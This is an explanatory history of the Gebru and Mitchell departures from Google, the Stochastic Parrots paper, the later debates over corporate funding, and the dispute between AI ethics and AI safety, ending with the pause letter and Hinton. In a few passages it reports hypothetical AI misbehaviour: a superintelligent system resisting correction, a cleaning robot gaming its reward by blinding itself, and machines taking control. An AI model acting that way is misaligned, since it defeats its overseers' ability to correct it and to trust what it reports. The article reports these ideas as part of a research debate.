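# The Gebru and Mitchell affair at Google and the split between AI ethics and AI safety

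## AI ethics, AI safety and the Google affair, to February 2021

The computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team, about a dozen people who studied the social effects of AI. Gebru left Google on 2 December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. Google says she resigned, but she says Google fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021. The affair consists of the two departures and the protests that followed.

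The affair is part of a wider division among people who worry about AI. Researchers in AI ethics study bias, labour conditions, accountability and corporate power in systems already in use. Researchers in AI safety try to keep advanced AI under control, and many of them took up the work because of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The split between the two communities began before 2020, but some AI ethics researchers brought up Google's treatment of Gebru and Mitchell in later disputes. It is harder to say whether the affair deepened the split or mainly gave people a story to tell about it.

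### Separate origins

AI ethics grew in large part out of worries about automated decisions. *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, Hardt and Barocas's announcement of a workshop in December 2014, pointed to the growing role of machine learning in employment, healthcare, education and policing. Moritz Hardt later recalled that colleagues thought the subject was silly because they believed humans were biased and algorithms were not. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), a reconstruction of the affair for WIRED, describes the early meetings as rather detached and mathematical. Participants looked for definitions of fairness that a programmer could write into code, and talked less about racism or economic pressure.

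In 2018 the workshop led to a full conference in New York, with more than 450 people expected. It took the name ACM FAccT after its 2020 meeting and became the field's main gathering. Google and Facebook Research were among the first funders.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a paper at that first conference, did a lot to change the field's tone. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Two existing benchmark sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces (79.6% in one, 86.2% in the other), so they built a new set balanced by skin type and gender. The programs got darker-skinned women wrong up to 34.7% of the time and lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. Gebru was working at Microsoft, which sold one of the three programs, and had given her bosses little warning. According to Simonite, a product manager questioned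 her about the study, but nothing worse happened.

AI safety started from a different worry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who co-founded a small research institute in 2000, asked how people could give a machine far more intelligent than themselves goals that would not lead it to destroy them. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that a sufficiently capable system with a slightly wrong objective would pursue it anyway, would have reason to resist correction, and could ruin humanity without malice.

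Machine learning researchers then gave the subject a more ordinary form. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five ways in which a system might cause accidents, and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot:

- It knocks over a vase because that is the faster route (negative side effects).
- It switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking).
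- It has to learn what to throw away although nobody has time to check every item (scalable oversight).
- It tries out a wet mop on an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
- It carries habits from an office onto a factory floor (distributional shift).

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a later guide to AI accidents, defines AI safety as a field concerned with long-term risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that people do. It calls "Concrete Problems" a landmark in that field. The paper fits this definition slightly awkwardly, because Amodei and colleagues wrote that accidents could be discussed without invoking superintelligence, and that such scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative. They also said they strongly supported work on fairness, but set it aside to focus on accidents. Three of the paper's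 six authors worked at Google Brain, the AI lab that later housed the Ethical AI team.

### Distance before the affair

Gebru distanced herself somewhat from the fear of superintelligence four years before she left Google. In 2016, while a doctoral student, she attended NIPS, the leading AI research conference, in Barcelona and counted six other Black people among several thousand attendees. Back in California she wrote a Facebook post, which *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (Metz, 2021) quotes at length. "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world," she wrote. She worried about "groupthink, insularity and arrogance in the A.I. community", at a time of hype and high demand for its members. She added that if the field kept many people out, its technology would benefit a few and harm a great many.

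The post was a complaint about who builds AI, and it mentioned machines only as a contrast. Gebru named no AI safety researcher, had not yet attended the fairness workshop, and was still mostly building AI systems. But in 2016 she already found it natural to set takeover by machines against the harm done by an exclusive profession.

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020), presented in February 2020, described "hostility between the two sides". One side called long-term concerns overblown and a distraction from real problems, while some on the other side held that long-term problems dwarfed any near-term concern. Critics of AI safety would use the distraction argument heavily after 2022, but it was in circulation at least ten months before Gebru's departure. Scepticism about long-term risk was also not limited to AI ethics. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the AI scientist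 Andrew Ng, who compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted to ease the tension between the two camps. A year earlier, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had written of "two seemingly separate communities" and proposed to bridge them. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the labels themselves were part of the problem. "Near-term" and "long-term", they argued, combine four separate choices: whether to study present or far more advanced systems, immediate or distant effects, well-understood or speculative problems, and harms of every size or only the largest. Separating these choices shows that some work belongs to neither camp. For instance, a biased algorithm in use today might entrench inequality for generations.

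Their scheme also explains how opponents failed to address each other's arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on it arriving soon. The two men actually disagreed about whether the problem was worth working on now.

The paper could do only so much to reconcile the two camps. Prunkl worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which people commonly placed in the long-term camp, and a taxonomy cannot settle who gets money and attention. A reviewer who summarised the paper for *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* agreed that the divide was artificial, but also called it "a sore and contentious point of discussion". Gebru's employment at Google ended six months later.

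### The Stochastic Parrots paper

The dispute at Google concerned large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. Google had begun using one, BERT, in its search engine in 2019. In June 2020 the AI company OpenAI released a much larger one, GPT-3. That September about 40 Google employees met to discuss the technology's future, but nobody had invited the Ethical AI team. The same month Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of such models. Bender had not, so they wrote a paper together.

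In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. They collected earlier findings and ran no new experiments.

Bender and colleagues first asked who is harmed by the energy used to train language models. An earlier study had estimated that one training procedure, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They pointed out that people in the Maldives and flooded parts of Sudan suffer the effects of climate change, while nobody was building comparable models in their languages.

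"Stochastic Parrots" treated the training data as a greater concern, arguing that a large collection is not necessarily diverse because every step of collection favours the same voices. The training text for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men. Another collection, which Google used to train a different model, excluded any page containing one of about 400 banned words, mostly sexual ones, and so also lost text from online spaces that LGBTQ people had built for themselves. A model trained on the remaining text learns and repeats its stereotypes. Developers cannot trace or correct the harm because nobody has recorded what such a collection contains. The paper called this "documentation debt" and recommended that developers collect only as much data as they can afford to document.

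The paper's title comes from its last main argument. Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model learns which words tend to follow which but has no access to what the words mean. Readers supply the meaning out of habit, because fluent text has always come from a person. They called such a model a stochastic parrot because it stitches together pieces of language according to probability. They saw a danger in people trusting the text it produces. Extremists could fill a recruitment forum with invented supporters, and a smooth translation could hide a serious error. They cited a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

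The paper does not mention existential risk, AGI or superintelligence. The nearest passage is a warning in the conclusion that applications built to mimic humans "bring risk of extreme harms", and the harms it lists are ones like stereotyping, extremism and wrongful arrest. The paper was therefore not an attack on AI safety. Bender and colleagues relied on a 2018 analysis of the growth in computing power that Dario Amodei, the first author of "Concrete Problems", wrote with a colleague. They thanked Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, both known for policy work at OpenAI, for comments or discussion. A 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training later cited the paper in support.

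### The two exits

Gebru and Mitchell already had a history of conflict with management. Two months after joining in 2018, Gebru complained on an internal mailing list about "toxic men" and how few women held senior posts. Mitchell told Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, that unfair reviews had held back her promotion. In 2019 they helped circulate a document about the treatment of women in the research teams. One Google researcher told Simonite that Gebru's behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and that some colleagues avoided subjects for fear of an argument with her. Gebru thought the arguments got problems noticed.

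On 19 November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a vice president of engineering, called Gebru to a video meeting at short notice. Kacholia gave her until 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving, to retract the paper or remove her own name and those of several team members from it. Kacholia passed a list of objections to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, who had instructions to read it aloud but not hand it over. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page response. On Monday 30 November Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm that she had either retracted the paper or removed the names.

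On Tuesday Gebru sent two emails. In one, she offered Kacholia to take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open review process. Otherwise she would leave, after allowing time for her team to adjust. In the other, sent to an internal list called Brain Women and Allies, she told readers to stop writing documents about diversity, since nobody was accountable for results, and accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices".

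Kacholia replied the next day that Google could not agree to the conditions and that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". She added that parts of the email to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru was travelling and first heard the news from one of her staff.

Dean gave employees the company's account in an email on Thursday. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces it in full, along with Gebru's. Dean wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying and that Google accepted "her decision to resign". He said the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. He also said it had reached the reviewers one day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks.

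Gebru denied that she had offered her resignation, VentureBeat reported at the time. In her email, she threatened to resign later, on a date still to be agreed. Google ended her employment at once and gave her conduct as a further reason, which looks much more like dismissing her than accepting a resignation.

The complaint about notice is harder to judge. Gebru wrote that she had told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, had sent it to more than 30 researchers, and had heard nothing from those departments for two months except requests for updates. Her account and Dean's can both be true if Dean meant the formal submission. Dean also complained of missing research. The published paper does mention smaller and more efficient models, but it also cites work from January 2021, so it is not quite the text that Google reviewed. The conference's reviewers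 accepted the paper, and even if Dean was right about the gaps, authors normally fix them in revision.

Gebru accused Google of censorship, racism and sexism. In December she told MIT Technology Review that she did not think the outcome was "just about this paper" and that Google had treated her more harshly than people guilty of gross misconduct.

Mitchell publicly agreed with Gebru, and wrote a script to search her own Google email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. On 20 January 2021 Google said that the search had set off a security alarm and that it had suspended her. It fired her on 19 February, more than two months after thousands of people had signed a petition supporting Gebru. Kahn (2021) reports in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* that Google said she had removed confidential business documents and other employees' private data.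 Mitchell's lawyers said that Google had fired her after she raised "concerns of race and gender equity". The accounts overlap here too, since Mitchell could have been collecting evidence of discrimination and breaking security rules at the same time. Dean declined to discuss the details.

The published paper came out that March with four names on it, one of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a thin disguise for Margaret Mitchell. According to its acknowledgments, seven people did the work and an employer made some of them remove their names. Bender (2022), in the lecture slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, credits the other three, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

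Nobody has established who first wanted the paper stopped. Dean wrote that he and Kacholia "ultimately made" the decision, but Kacholia had told Gebru that product leaders and others found the work unacceptable, and Simonite could not find out exactly who they were or why they objected. One Google employee told him that resistance to research grew as the research came closer to search and advertising, the company's main sources of income. Other people suspected rival responsible AI teams at Google that had closer ties to its products. It is also unclear why managers forced Gebru out within a day when the public reaction was easy to foresee.

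All of these suspects were inside Google, and none of the accounts describes anyone blocking the paper on behalf of AI safety or over a view about existential risk. Gebru herself suspected certain vice presidents but did not name them. She could not imagine that Dean had started it, and was surprised he had signed off on it.

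## How the affair changed AI ethics, 2020 to 2022

Within days of Gebru's exit, her supporters posted a petition. In the text Gizmodo printed, the signatories said Google had dismissed her "following unprecedented research censorship" and asked Google Research to strengthen its commitment to research integrity. By 15 December 2020, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 people outside the company had signed, according to MIT Technology Review. Few Google employees signed after that: *Ex-Google researcher*, Brown's account of a talk Gebru gave in 2021, puts the employee total at almost 2,700.

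A group of Google AI researchers also sent management a list of demands, which Bloomberg (2020) obtained. They no longer wanted to report to Kacholia, writing, "We have lost trust in her as a leader." At about the same time, according to Simonite, the rest of the Ethical AI team emailed Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also asking for an apology and for Gebru's reinstatement. Gebru did not return. David Baker, a director, resigned over her treatment after 16 years at Google. Samy Bengio, who had managed both women and who Gebru said was horrified by what happened, left after 14 years and joined Apple.

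Gebru had critics at Google. In the summer of 2020, a colleague posted an enthusiastic message about a new text generator on an internal mailing list, and Gebru warned in reply that such systems could produce racist and sexist language. Others answered the first message and ignored hers. She called this a common and toxic pattern, and a heated argument about racism and sexism followed. Simonite found that even colleagues who thought she had behaved in ways unbecoming of a corporate researcher considered Google's response ham-handed. Dean later said he was sorry that the company had not handled the matter "with more sensitivity".

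### Accountability from outside

Deborah Raji, a researcher whom Gebru had drawn into the field in 2017, told Simonite that people had hoped tech companies would regulate themselves to some degree. Now, she said, everyone knew that "the true accountability needs to come from the outside", because an insider can only do so much to protect people. Gebru had reached a similar view before she lost her job. In her email to Brain Women and Allies, which Platformer published, she advised colleagues to think about what pressure they could apply from outside. She believed the Congressional Black Caucus had first forced tech companies to report their diversity figures.

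Two weeks after her exit, Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she wanted government oversight and more independent research, so that researchers could choose something other than a corporation or DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. She did not conclude that companies should stop studying AI ethics, and she did not consider universities a clean alternative. In her view, universities had the same racism and sexism as companies, and the same people moved between them.

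Some of the best evidence for Raji's view came from other people's papers. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) described a "sensitive topics" review at Google. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they took up subjects such as face analysis or the sorting of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. But three employees told the reporters, Dave and Dastin, that the policy began in June 2020, six months before Gebru left, so the affair drew attention to the tighter review but did not cause it.

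One of the three papers showed that large language models can leak the text they were trained on. In February 2021 a co-author, Nicholas Carlini, emailed hundreds of colleagues about the changes Google's lawyers had made to it. According to Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), the lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had deleted references to Google's own technology. Carlini called this "Big Brother stepping in". Google replied that it had no problem with the topic and had corrected legal terms that the authors used inaccurately, though this hardly explains the change from "dangers" to "risks".

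At a staff meeting that month, Dean admitted that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing". Executives promised a questionnaire to sort papers by risk and said most would need no extra vetting. Dean also said he wanted research on AI ethics, including AI's environmental costs, but objected to citing data "off by close to a factor of a hundred". Gebru defended the citation. Google put Marian Croak, one of its few Black vice presidents, in charge of ten teams working on responsible AI and related subjects, and hired consultants to assess racial equity in the division.

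A Google source later told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. So most researchers may have had an easier time, while those most likely to criticise Google's products faced closer supervision. Dean announced that progress on diversity would count in top executives' performance reviews, which was close to one of the things Gebru had wanted.

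### Race and gender

In a document from December 2020, Mitchell wrote that Gebru's firing seemed to come from the same racism and sexism that AI systems tend to absorb, and from the same lack of foresight that she saw at the core of modern technology. Her team had tried to imagine a better society and work backwards to the research needed now. That required people with different experiences, since a group of similar people would not foresee everyone its products might harm. By this reasoning, Google also damaged the team's way of doing research when it fired Gebru.

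Mitchell also objected that the internal reviewers knew who had written the paper while remaining anonymous to the authors. She cited research linking that arrangement to bias against women.

In January 2021 Katlyn Turner, Danielle Wood and a colleague published an article that placed the firing in a much longer history. They described an "Abuse and Misogynoir Playbook" (misogynoir is contempt for Black women), a sequence of tactics from disbelief and dismissal to erasure. They found this sequence both in Gebru's case and in the treatment of the eighteenth-century poet Phillis Wheatley. The comparison helps explain why so many people recognised the story at once, but it is not evidence of what Google's managers were thinking.

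Alex Hanna, a sociologist on the Ethical AI team, made a more detailed case when she resigned in February 2022. A tech workers' newsletter published her resignation letter with one from a departing engineer, under the title *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (Hanna and Baker, 2022). Hanna called Google "a white tech organization", meaning that its ordinary ways of hiring, promoting and making money protected white people's position while appearing neutral about race. She wrote that Google Research had never recruited a Black woman as a research scientist before Gebru. At one staff meeting, an executive said the division had too few Black women to publish a figure for their dissatisfaction without possibly identifying them.

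Hanna borrowed from the feminist scholar Sara Ahmed the idea that people who complain learn how an institution really works, including which rules it applies strictly and to whom. Her best example was Dean's charge that Gebru had given reviewers one day's notice when the rules required two weeks. Google employees had answered that nearly half of the papers in the system were approved within a day of their deadline or later. If they were right, Google enforced a rule against Gebru that it rarely enforced against others. That would not show that race was the reason, because the paper also criticised a technology that Google was selling.

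### Unions and whistleblowers

Hanna and Meredith Whittaker had already proposed remedies in *Timnit Gebru's Exit From Google Exposes a Crisis in AI*, a WIRED essay published on 31 December 2020. Whittaker had clashed with Google's management over military AI and left the company in 2019. The two argued that a few companies paid for most AI research, including much of the work at universities, and could therefore play down or silence criticism of their products. They added that those who profited were mostly white men, while those most likely to suffer were mostly women, the poor, and racial, religious and gender minorities.

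Hanna and Whittaker's first priority was a union for AI workers, whose rare skills make them hard to replace and give them bargaining power. Protests by Google employees had already changed the company's policy on military AI. They also wanted a tax on the large companies to fund independent research, and laws to protect whistleblowers and let people refuse to have AI used on them. Gebru's case shows why they put the union first, since Google removed her in a day even though her skills were about as sought-after as anyone's.

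The Alphabet Workers Union formed in January 2021, and Mitchell was a member, VentureBeat reported. Google dismissed her the next month. In the talk that Brown covered, Gebru asked for stronger labour law, whistleblower protection for AI researchers and better laws against discrimination. She thought discrimination law mattered for research because people from marginalised groups are often the first to notice a harm and push hardest about it, so they are the ones who get into trouble. In April 2021, founding editors of a new AI ethics journal asked industry researchers to disclose who had vetted their work and how.

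### Google's money

FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship a little over a week after Mitchell's dismissal. Michael Ekstrand, who co-chaired sponsorship, told VentureBeat that having Google as a sponsor in 2021 "would not be in the best interests of the community". The organisers were defending their own colleagues, since Gebru had co-founded the conference and both women helped run its programme. The suspension covered only one year, and DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google, remained a sponsor alongside Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI.

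Others turned down Google funding. Luke Stark of the University of Western Ontario, who studies AI's effects on society, refused a $60,000 grant. When he applied in December 2020, he had considered the Ethical AI team a "strong example" of what corporate researchers could do. Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021), three groups that promote diversity in the field, condemned the dismissals of Gebru, Mitchell, and April Christina Curley, a recruiter. They gave up Google's sponsorship until the company addressed the harm, The Next Web (2021) reported. Gebru had co-founded Black in AI, so this protest too began partly among her friends. According to Inside Higher Ed, a group of academics urged universities to stop taking Google's money until the company accepted research standards that outsiders could enforce.

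Few researchers could afford to turn down money from large tech companies. VentureBeat cited a 2020 analysis which found that nearly 60% of researchers at four prominent universities had taken such money. Joy Buolamwini said Gebru's firing "severely undermines Google's credibility" in AI ethics (Fortune, 2020), and in May 2021 Dean conceded a "reputational hit". That same month, Google announced a bigger role for large language models in its search engine.

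Gebru responded by founding the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which she launched on 2 December 2021, a year to the day after her exit. In its launch statement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), DAIR promised to counter "Big Tech's pervasive influence" and let researchers around the world choose questions that mattered to their own communities. It started with $3.7 million from foundations, according to The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru’s new lab challenge big tech’s control over AI research?* (2021). The launch statement names the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. Tech Brew (2021) also lists the Rockefeller Foundation, which announced a grant of nearly $200,000 the following March in its *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022).

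Gebru knew that foundation funding did not solve the problem of independence. She wrote in The Guardian that the tech leaders who pushed out people like her also controlled "big philanthropy", and that if she offended a funder, her colleagues could lose their jobs. DAIR therefore planned to earn some of its income from consulting on AI ethics, although this would make it partly dependent on clients.

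### Corporate capture at FAccT

Some researchers also worried that their main conference was too close to industry. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) drew on an anonymous survey of 60 authors, reviewers and organisers. One respondent feared that companies would adopt the field's ideas in ways that barely helped anyone and lent harmful systems "a false sense of legitimacy".

Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) took the complaint much further in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*. Corporate capture means that companies shape the research field or regulator that is supposed to examine them. Young and colleagues drew lessons from research funded by tobacco and drug companies, studied one FAccT paper closely, and looked at who ran and paid for the conference.

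They chose a 2021 paper that audited hiring software from a company called Pymetrics. The software gives job applicants a set of tasks and scores the applicants by how similar they are to employees whom the employer considers successful. The auditors, led by researchers at Northeastern University, found that the software passed an American rule of thumb for discrimination, which says that no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. For instance, if a company picks half of its male applicants, it should pick at least 40% of the women.

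Pymetrics had paid for the audit and set its limits, and four of the eight authors worked there, including the chief executive. The published paper disclosed all this, but FAccT's reviewers saw a version without names, and the conference did not require full disclosure of funding at that stage. Young and colleagues objected that the auditors had accepted the company's narrow definition of fairness and that publication gave the result the conference's authority. They also said Pymetrics later used the paper to advertise its product as "independently audited", but the company post they cite dates from May 2020, before the conference had published anything about the audit.

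They found similar problems in how FAccT was organised. At least nine members of its steering committee worked for tech companies, and nobody on the executive committee came from a civil rights or activist group. They argued that the conference gave a false impression of agreement by publishing company-funded studies alongside critical ones. They proposed a public register of research funding, a much larger role for activists, and open debates in the programme.

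The study makes a good case that FAccT handled conflicts of interest badly, at least in 2021. It cannot show how often company money changes results in AI ethics, because it examines only one paper in detail. In medicine, by contrast, researchers have compared large numbers of sponsored and unsponsored trials. Young and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would have submitted the audit if Pymetrics had failed it, which is plausible but untested. They disclosed a social connection to the founder of one of the company's competitors.

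### An older grievance

Young and colleagues mentioned the Google affair in one sentence, as an example of a company trying to censor research critical of its business. Most of the history they recounted came before the affair. In 2018 scholars withdrew from a privacy conference in Amsterdam because its sponsors included Palantir, a data company that worked for American immigration enforcement, and a similar campaign followed at another conference in 2019. Gebru had signed a letter against Google's military work before she joined the company.

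The field of AI ethics, its conference and its distrust of corporate money therefore all predated the affair. Savannah Thais, a Princeton researcher who helped write the journal editors' proposal, told Simonite that they "had been trying to poke on this issue already" and that Gebru's firing "catapulted" it into the mainstream. The affair seems to have given an existing complaint a famous example. It also led to a new institute that several former members of Google's team joined.

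AI ethics researchers still worked at companies. Mitchell later joined another company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Simonite noted that jobs outside industry were scarcer and paid much less.

The team at Google also looked beyond present harms, though AI ethics was later portrayed as caring only about those. Mitchell's 2020 document describes the team's work as "long-term thinking", and Gebru told MIT Technology Review that meaningful AI ethics required foresight. They were not talking about extinction, but about anticipating what a technology would do to vulnerable people before a company built it.

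In 2021 people in the field expected a different split from the one with AI safety. Whittaker predicted a clearer division between research inside tech companies and research at institutions such as her own. Hanna's resignation letter criticised OpenAI, but for its whiteness and its wealthy backers. The WIRED essay opened with some scorn for speculation that GPT-3 had achieved AGI. Hanna and Whittaker saw this speculation as enthusiasm that served the industry's profits. In DAIR's launch statement Gebru complained that people had raised AI "to a superhuman level" and made it seem beyond human control. Neither the essay nor the statement mentioned AI safety researchers, and it was November 2022 before Gebru published her essay against effective altruism, a movement that funds much of their work.

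## The quarrel over existential risk, November 2022 to mid-2023

On 30 November 2022 WIRED published Gebru's essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, in which she shifted her focus from Google to AI safety. She had criticised the field on Twitter before, but here she made a full case against effective altruism. Effective altruists try to work out, with evidence and calculation, how to do the most good, and many of them had concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe was the top priority. The movement was already in trouble because FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest funders, had gone bankrupt that month.

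Much of the essay was about money. "Research priorities follow the funding," Gebru wrote. She listed Bankman-Fried, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others as rich backers of efforts to prevent an AGI apocalypse. Musk and Thiel had helped found OpenAI in 2015. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI executives, had raised $704 million, most of it from effective altruist billionaires, according to Gebru. The movement also paid for recruitment on university campuses. Bankman-Fried's charity was the advertised sponsor of a safety workshop at a leading AI conference, with $100,000 in prizes for the best papers, a sum Gebru had not seen in any academic discipline.

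She argued that this money had helped start a race. In her account, OpenAI built GPT-3 in its quest for beneficial AGI, other companies competed to build larger models, and she and Mitchell described the dangers in the paper that "resulted in our highly publicized firing from Google". She gave the affair only part of a sentence. But she and her supporters had until then blamed Google for the firings, and she now presented them as one episode in a race that people who feared AGI had begun.

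Gebru's claims about Anthropic and the workshop were well supported. Her case that effective altruism drove OpenAI was weaker. It relied on Musk and Thiel having spoken at the movement's conferences, and on Musk having called longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, a close match for his own philosophy. Two of her main examples of harm came from Meta and Stability AI, which she did not connect to the movement. Meta had withdrawn the public demo of its Galactica model after three days because it produced scientific-looking articles on subjects such as the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Stability AI had released an image generator with few restrictions. Google had a language model in its search engine before GPT-3 existed, and commercial competition explains much of the race.

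Someone reposted the essay on an effective altruist forum and proposed a database of "misinformation targeting EA". One reader replied that the database would waste time and put off thoughtful people. Another thought Gebru was wrong to say that investors had co-opted AI safety, but wrote that the best way to disprove her claim was to address the harms she described.

### The pause letter

OpenAI released ChatGPT on the day Gebru's essay appeared, and the more capable GPT-4 the following March. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, responded with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. It called on labs and independent experts to use the pause to agree on safety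 rules that outsiders could audit. The signatories included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and two eminent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The institute's website now lists 31,810 signatures.

The institute condemned an "out-of-control race" to build ever more powerful systems, a complaint close to the one Gebru had made four months earlier. The letter also cited her. It opens with the claim that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and a footnote lists twelve works in support. The list is alphabetical, so *Stochastic Parrots* comes first, followed by Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *Stochastic Parrots* was an odd choice to support that claim, because it had denied that language models understand anything.

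Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied on 31 March in the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which DAIR published. They began by agreeing with several of the recommendations, which they said they had proposed in 2021. One was watermarking, which marks AI-generated media so that people can tell it from the real thing. They also agreed that unelected tech leaders should not decide whether to build such systems, and added that academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley should not decide either.

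Their main objection was that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They thought that language such as the institute's "powerful digital minds" misled people by encouraging them to trust whatever a chatbot produced and by making the machine seem responsible for what its makers had done. They described the institute as longtermist and called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm AI systems already do. They said the letter left out three present harms: companies exploited workers and took data on a massive scale, synthetic media reproduced oppression and polluted public information, and power was becoming concentrated among a few people.

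They held the builders responsible and wanted regulation that would make companies label synthetic media, document and disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants who face automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering a model's output. The institute had written that society needed time to adapt to AI. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the critics' reply, "We should be building machines that work for us." A footnote in the institute's letter listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had paused, and the critics pointed out that eugenics had done real harm and still continues.

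The letter addressed some present harms, so the charge that it ignored them all goes too far. In it, the institute asked whether machines should be allowed to flood the public with propaganda or take over people's jobs, and called for liability for harm that AI causes. It did not mention exploited workers or stolen data. The two groups were fairly close on policy but disagreed about what the danger was and who should have the authority to deal with it.

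The statement did not mention the firings, but reporters did. When Bender complained on Twitter that the letter fed the hype it claimed to warn against, Fortune noted that her paper had contributed to Google's decision to fire Gebru. The press was already presenting the dispute as a sequel to the affair, while the authors were arguing about hype and regulation.

Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She said the letter treated questionable ideas as given and set priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. She added that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, but the institute's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter and that people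 should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. Tegmark also defended the footnote, saying that citing people "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. This defence fails for the Stochastic Parrots paper, which denied the intelligence that the sentence assumes.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut also objected to the letter, although her work suggested she would support it. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), she and a co-author had argued that existing AI systems could make other existential risks worse, and offered this as a way to connect research on present harms with research on extinction. She told Reuters that AI did not need human-level intelligence to worsen those risks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and whose work the letter also cited, stood by the letter.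 He thought it was sensible to consider unlikely but devastating events.

Many people who signed did not share the institute's emphasis. Isabella Struckman, an MIT student, and Sofie Kupiec, a recent graduate, interviewed or sent questionnaires to 37 signatories for Communications of the ACM, a computer science magazine. Many of the 37 neither expected nor wanted a pause, and existential risk was not their main concern. They signed because companies were releasing systems without understanding them or testing them enough. Some hoped the letter would give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, and others wanted to hurry regulators or inform the public.

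The signatories worried about misinformation, job losses, the power of large tech companies, and small, uniform groups of designers building their own values into products used worldwide. Struckman and Kupiec also heard concerns about abusive data-labelling work and environmental costs. Most of these concerns would have fit in "Stochastic Parrots". Thirty-seven people are too few to represent tens of thousands of signatories, but their answers make it hard to treat a signature as support for AI safety and opposition to AI ethics.

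### Hinton and the women at Google

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to warn that machines might become more intelligent than people and take control. On CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2023) on 2 May, Tapper asked him about Gebru. Hinton replied that her concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines taking over, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). He also said it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company.

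Fortune reported that Mitchell said she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's ouster. Meredith Whittaker, by then president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, was harsher. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" by a man who "didn't really show up" when Gebru, Mitchell and others took real risks much earlier in their careers. She also said she had not seen him at her own protests inside Google. She said that women, particularly women of colour, had raised the earliest and most concrete concerns about AI, and that people found them easy to ignore.

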